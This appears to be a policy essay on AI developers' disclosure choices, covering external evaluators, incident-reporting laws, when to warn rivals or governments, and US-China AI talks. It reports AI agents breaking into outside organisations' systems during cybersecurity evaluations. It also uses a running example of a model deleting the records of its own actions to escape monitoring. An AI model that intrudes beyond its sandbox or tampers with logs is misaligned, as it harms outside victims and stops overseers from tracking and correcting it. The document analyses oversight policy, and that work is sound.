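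In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, who often don't know which records to ask for until an employee mentions them.

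Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another weak point. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties.

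The evaluators' right to describe what the company withheld may be the most useful term in these agreements. Transluce will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Readers can then judge how far to trust the conclusions. It is too early to judge the OpenAI pilots by their results, because Transluce's runs into January 2027 and Apollo's is longer.

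### Looking for a hidden project

Evaluators inside a company can examine the projects they know about. To show that the company has no other projects, someone would have to account for everything it could have used to run one.

If outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power to within 5%, a developer with 100,000 chips could hide 5,000 of them. In a year, those 5,000 could do as much computation as all 100,000 do in 18 days. If they were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed, that would be about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Counting chips can therefore rule out a secret attempt to build the world's largest model, but not a secret project to test a new method on a smaller one.

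A company can have several unreleased models. In its work at Anthropic, METR described three that had finished training between July and October 2026, and another from 2022. But Anthropic supplied the codenames, so the list may omit models that the company and its staff chose not to share.

Insiders are often the best source. American intelligence did not detect most of Iraq's biological weapons programme, which became known after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Outsiders can't count on such a defection, but a company with hundreds of researchers would struggle to keep a large project secret if those researchers were free to talk.

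### When companies report their own incidents

A company's honesty about an incident can be judged only from the time the company learns of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI published a full report on 26 August, alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

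The victim told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Under a law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them, OpenAI would not have had to report until 23 July. A duty to monitor agents closely enough to notice an attack would have helped more.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its own incidents. On 30 July, it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest of which was in April. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet. The gap of more than three months does not by itself show that Anthropic hid anything, because a developer that believes a test is sealed has little reason to look for victims outside it.

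ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Hugging Face revelations as the start of a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. One company's disclosure may have led others to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to admit what they already knew. In November, California sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That number depends on what counts as an incident. To check it, someone would have to go through OpenAI's logs, including those from tests where nobody had noticed anything wrong.

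## Choosing who should learn what

A developer with something to disclose must decide what to say, to whom, when and in how much detail. It can be open with one audience and more secretive with another, for example by telling its regulator everything immediately and giving the public a summary six months later. People debating transparency tend to skip most of these decisions and ask only whether a company should be open or secretive.

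### Four recipients

The information could go to the public, to rival developers, to a government body, or to an auditor who has promised to keep the details secret.

| | The public | Rivals | A government body | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can prepare, but rivals find out too | May hurry if they are close behind | Can prepare defences, or back a national race | Can confirm it without setting off a reaction |
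| Safety level | Can favour careful companies | Can afford more care if the developer is careful | Can enforce a minimum | Can compare claims with records |
| Risk estimate | Can press every developer to respond | Can combine it with their own, if they believe it | Can compare several developers' estimates | Can check it against the evidence |
| Intention | Can hold the company to a promise | Can match a delay, or exploit it | Can turn a promise into a rule | Can confirm the plan, which may then change |

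Rivals learn whatever the public learns, so publishing a capability affects the race at least as much as telling rivals directly. The effect may be larger, because investors and politicians also see the information and may press lagging companies to catch up. The advantage of publishing is that no single official or company can then withhold the information.

A government can do things nobody else can, such as order a delay or warn hospitals to fix their software before the release of a model that could attack it. But it may also be a competitor. In the Intelligence Rising games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players split into national blocs, with American companies siding with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. A government that learns its country is ahead may want to extend the lead.

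Telling an auditor has almost no effect on the race, because nobody else reacts. For the same reason, an auditor who finds something alarming but is not allowed to tell anyone can protect only the company's own users.

### One finding, four routes

Suppose a developer has trained a model that its staff think is six months ahead of anything its rivals have. While employees are using it for ordinary work, the model starts deleting the records of its own actions. The staff trace the problem to training on automatically graded tasks, a method most of their rivals also use.

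Warning rivals about the fault lets them look for it in their own models, but telling them about the lead gives them a reason to hurry, so it helps to share the warning without revealing the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's next model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, with 10 percentage points coming from this fault and 10 from everything else. If the warning lets the rival remove the fault, the risk falls to 10%. If the rival also learns about the lead, it skips other tests, which adds 15 points and brings the risk to 25%, higher than if it had heard nothing.

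| What the rival learns | Risk from this fault | Risk from everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| The fault | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| The lead | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Both | 0% | 25% | 25% |

With these numbers, telling the rival everything is worse than telling it nothing. If news of the lead added less than 10 points, telling it everything would be better than telling it nothing, but sharing only the fault would still be better than either.

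**The public.** If the developer publishes the whole finding immediately, its rivals end up in the last row. Outside researchers could help find a fix, and customers could ask other companies whether their models have the same fault. If the model had already harmed people or might have copied itself elsewhere, the developer would have to warn the public immediately, regardless of the effect on the race. Otherwise, it can wait until the model is fixed and ready for release, when rivals are about to learn how good it is anyway.

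**Rivals.** The developer can send rivals a description of the fault and a test for it, without naming the affected model. Rivals have good reason to distrust a competitor's warning, but they can check this one by running the test on their own models.

**A government body** needs to know about the fault to help it decide whether to step in, and about the lead to judge how soon other companies or countries will have a similar model. But officials might treat the lead as a national asset and press the company to go faster, or the news might leak.

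An auditor can confirm that the fault exists and that the fix works, but a strict promise of secrecy would leave every rival exposed to the same fault. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has this limitation because it bars Transluce from publishing anything about internal-only models. A better contract would let the auditor describe a shared fault to the government and other developers, even if everything else stayed private.

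A warning about a training method loses value every week it is delayed, because rivals may already be using the method. News of a six-month lead becomes less dangerous to reveal as rivals catch up or the model is released. So the developer should probably tell the government and the auditor both facts immediately, tell rivals about the fault within days, and publish the rest at release.

### When a warning gives away the lead

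Rivals may guess more than the developer tells them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer has a far more capable model. If this fault turns up in 90% of such models and 30% of ordinary ones, the warning raises the rival's estimate to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

If the rival's extra haste grows in proportion to its belief, that haste adds about 4 points of risk, rather than the 15 it would add if the rival were certain of the lead. The total risk is then 14%, still well below the 20% under silence. With these numbers, the warning does more harm than good only if it makes the rival more than 73% sure of the lead, which would require the fault to be over 11 times as common in far more capable models as in ordinary ones.

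Disclosing some faults also reveals capabilities. If a developer reports that its model escaped from a sealed test environment by finding an unknown software flaw, competitors learn that the model can find such flaws. OpenAI could not have admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face without revealing that they were able to. Sharing a fix can also give away a developer's lead if the fix works only with the method that made its model so good.

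The developer can then try to hide that a warning came from it. A trusted body could collect warnings from several companies and pass them on without names, or send them out on a fixed date each month so that the timing doesn't reveal the source. These measures help hide which company is ahead, but rivals may still infer that one of them is. A rival that would cut its precautions after learning that any competitor had a large lead might therefore still do so.

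If any warning would reveal the developer's lead, the choice depends on how many competitors share the fault. A fault in one company's private method is hardly worth announcing to rivals before release. But if every competitor's next model will have the fault, the developer should probably warn them, even if this causes some racing.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on it. According to the think tank Brookings, the report's contents include the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The larger companies must also publish a safety framework. They may remove trade secrets and material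 that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Larger developers must also tell the state about models they have not released. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that every three months they send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary assessing catastrophic risks from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

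Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

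The model in the example deleted its records during ordinary work. If that misled the staff who monitor it and indicated a higher risk of catastrophe, the developer would have 15 days to report it. If the model had deleted them only in a test for such behaviour, the developer would not have to report an incident, though the fault might appear in its next quarterly summary. Companies that test hard for deception are therefore more likely to find it in tests, where it isn't a reportable incident. This rule avoids punishing companies for testing, but the state may learn of the fault later and in less detail.

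The incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. That is enough to alert an official but probably not enough for another company to reproduce the fault. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state may share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, a list that does not include rival developers. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents, but a rival could receive it many months after training its next model in the same way.

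SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes companies' public statements about it a little more credible. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, and someone still has to discover the lie.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law as a result of amendments. The main difference for disclosure is that developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, so a company may have to follow different rules in three states.

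The European Union asks developers for more information but gives the public less. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations or the developer learns that it will. Officials learn from this notice alone that a large model is coming. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and, for each model they put on the market, a report on its risks, tests and safeguards. The companies publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and officials must protect trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

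| Rule | What the public sees | What officials see | Time to report an incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same documents | Incidents, among other filings | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
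| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries, where necessary | Notice of large models, full frameworks and reports, incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
| White House accord | No enforceable right to see anything | No enforceable right to see anything | None that the law enforces | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. The accord relies on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In the example, the finding might therefore reach only the auditor and the board.

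None of these rules gets a warning about the fault quickly to the rivals that could use it. They were written mainly to inform governments and customers, and in practice they leave companies to decide whether to warn competitors. They do keep a company's lead fairly private before release, although the law's drafters were probably thinking more about trade secrets than about races between AI developers.

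### Warnings between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. A description of the fault and a test for it would fit the agreement well. But none of the six companies is Chinese, and an agreement to share does not oblige a company to share any particular finding.

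Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other. In the United States, competitors can violate it by agreeing to restrain trade, and exchanging prices or launch plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Sharing technical warnings carries less legal risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust problems, because such information is technical and differs from prices or business plans.

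In the example, antitrust law and the race models both give reasons to share the fault but not the lead. Antitrust lawyers can accept a message like "Training in this way makes models delete their records, and here is how to check". They would worry about "Our model is six months ahead and we launch in March", which might also speed up the race.

Antitrust law becomes an obstacle when companies want to slow down together. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, sharing failures reduced bad launches only when firms could also agree on when to launch, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to delay their products. A company could still announce its own delay and hope that others follow. A government could also set the delay, so that companies would be following a rule rather than making a private deal.

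### Sharing among national safety institutes

Governments that receive a finding also have to decide who else should learn it. Thurnherr proposed in 2025 that the British and American AI safety institutes sort what they know into three groups before sharing it with other countries' institutes. The sorting would depend on whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

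| Group | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards, risk management standards, definitions of an incident, testing software | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Risk estimates, forecasts, detailed test methods, results from models already released | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results and access before release, weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Don't share with the whole network, but perhaps with a trusted ally |

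The finding in the example has parts that would fall into each of the three groups. The institutes could share a standard for testing whether models tamper with their records. They would have to think harder about sharing their estimate of how dangerous the fault is, and they would keep the results for the unreleased model to themselves or share them with one close ally.

Thurnherr argues for sharing partly because foreign institutes can take on some of the testing if they don't have to start from nothing. Shared standards also make it harder for a developer to move to whichever country scrutinizes it least. But she warns that avoiding all duplication would leave everyone relying on the same methods. If every institute used the same test and it missed a risk, none of them would notice.

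The proposal disadvantages countries without leading AI companies. They would hear about the most dangerous models only after release, but a model can cause harm abroad before then, as the break-ins during the summer of 2026 showed. Thurnherr's categories are also broad, as she says. For example, "A model from one of our companies may delete its records" is a pre-release result, but it reveals far less than a full set of scores, and the institutes could reasonably share it sooner.

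Safety and capability information also overlap. Thurnherr points out that research that makes AI systems safer also tends to make them more reliable, and therefore more useful. An institute that shares a way to stop a model from making reckless mistakes during long tasks may also help a rival country build a better model.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. This is the most important route between states because it links the two governments most likely to see each other as rivals in an AI race.

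It is much less clear what the line will be used for. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. Thurnherr includes definitions of an incident among the things governments can safely share, so the two sides could agree on one without revealing anything about their models.

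The channel would be most useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial by phone would not be convincing on its own, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. It would be more convincing to warn the victim before it noticed anything, or to share the addresses the agents were using so that the victim could block them, because a real attacker would be reluctant to give up surprise or access.

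The two governments also plan to exchange testing methods. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is a sensible place to begin, because sharing testing methods reveals little about who is ahead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,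 so each side can decide later what it agreed to.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and officials prepared the next one through the two countries' trade talks. One advantage is that the officials already know each other. But a warning about a dangerous model might reach the same people who are arguing about tariffs and chip exports, and they might suspect it was a bargaining move.

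Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to hold these talks. The race models would predict roughly the same for a leader who believes its lead is wide. Chan's view also suggests that the talks could suffer if China suddenly released a model that matched America's best.

### How open to be

One argument for wide openness is accountability. If an AI agent steals someone's data, that person has an interest in knowing what the agent's developer knew, and a confidential summary in a government office doesn't help them much. Officials may also fail to act on a warning because they are cautious, lack staff or want to help a national champion. If the warning is published, journalists, courts and voters can ask why officials didn't act.

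Outside scrutiny also finds mistakes. Internal staff and a handful of auditors may share assumptions, as the designers of the hydrogen bomb did about lithium-7. Thousands of outside researchers are more likely to include someone who doubts those assumptions.

Openness can also build the trust that agreements need. Rivals that have seen years of accurate reports from each other have some basis for believing the next one. If they had kept everything secret until they needed a deal, they would have to build that trust from nothing during a crisis.

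Those who favour restraint can answer that most of these benefits don't require telling everyone everything. Courts can demand confidential records, auditors can bring in outsiders, and rivals can exchange reports privately. This argument is reasonable when the official or auditor is competent and independent, but much weaker when the government is itself racing or the company picks and pays the auditor. In those cases, publication offers some protection if private oversight fails, and is worth doing even if it makes the race somewhat worse.

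*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) makes the best-known argument for restraint. Bostrom thinks openness is mostly good in the short term, because it spreads useful technology faster. He worries about the period just before someone builds very advanced AI. If developers publish their science and source code then, followers stay close behind the leader, and the leader can't adopt safety measures that slow it down without risking its lead. For example, a developer with a six-month lead could spend five months on extra safety work and still finish first. If publishing its methods cut the lead to two months, the same work would put it three months behind.

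Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long term, while openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race closer. That division fits the example well, because the fault and its fix concern safety and the lead concerns capability. He also thinks openness makes it harder for one small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, an advantage the race models ignore.

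Theft is a second reason to limit sharing, because each extra recipient is another place from which information can leak. But if a rival state has already stolen the information, as often happened in the Intelligence Rising games, secrecy hides it only from the developer's own public, honest researchers and weaker competitors. Secrecy makes most sense for things a company can protect, such as weights behind strong security, and least sense for a benchmark score that hundreds of employees have seen.

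A company may be justified in hiding a narrow lead to avoid spurring its rivals, but that is a poor reason to hide how it tests its models, what went wrong in an incident, or how long its safety work will take. Companies that cite race dynamics to withhold this information should have to say which rival would react and how.

Information also doesn't guarantee a good response. After 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that changing how people develop and govern AI takes more than providing information or lobbying. Even after a clear warning, a government needs the power to act on it and a rival needs a reason to care.

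### Trading discoveries for restraint

Leaders can also trade information for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, studies pacts in which a laggard gives up a dangerous technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly offers civilian nuclear help to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

If being first is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. An example with invented numbers shows how both limits could arise. Suppose the laggard decides each year whether to race, and the leader loses as much from each discovery as the laggard gains.

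| Gap | What the laggard gains by racing | Most that the leader has to share | What the leader loses if the laggard races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 40 | 15 | 60 | The leader can't offer enough |
| 1 year | 25 | 40 | 35 | A bargain works at a price between 25 and 35 |
| 4 years | 12 | 80 | 8 | The leader would rather not pay |

When the two competitors are nearly level, the laggard has a good chance of winning, and the leader knows little that the laggard doesn't. When the leader is very far ahead, it has plenty to share but barely fears the laggard, which still wants the technology for itself.

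The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard would have good reason to refuse. Suppose the laggard is one year behind and stops work in return for yearly payments of 30. After three years it is four years behind, and the leader would lose only 8 if the laggard started again. The leader would then stop paying, so a laggard that can foresee this will race from the start.

Shared discoveries can solve the problem if they keep the laggard close enough to start racing again should the leader stop sharing. This threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing without a court to enforce the agreement. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly, which matters for AI because thorough inspections can expose too many secrets.

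In AI, the hardest part is finding discoveries to share that are valuable but don't help with the dangerous technology. A reactor for generating power is somewhat different from a bomb, whereas a better general-purpose model may help its owner with medicine, chip design and the research that the laggard has promised not to do. Finished products, such as new drugs or the output of a model that the leader keeps on its own computers, would be safer to share than methods. But sharing only products might not keep the laggard close enough to make its threat believable.

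Both sides would also need to know roughly how large the gap is. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, but this covers only released models, and nobody has measured what either country would gain or lose in a race. The laggard may demand too much if the leader hides a wide lead. It may also accept a bargain because the leader exaggerated a narrow lead, then abandon it on learning the truth. A leader that wanted such a pact would therefore have to show the laggard, or an auditor both sides trust, roughly how far ahead it was.
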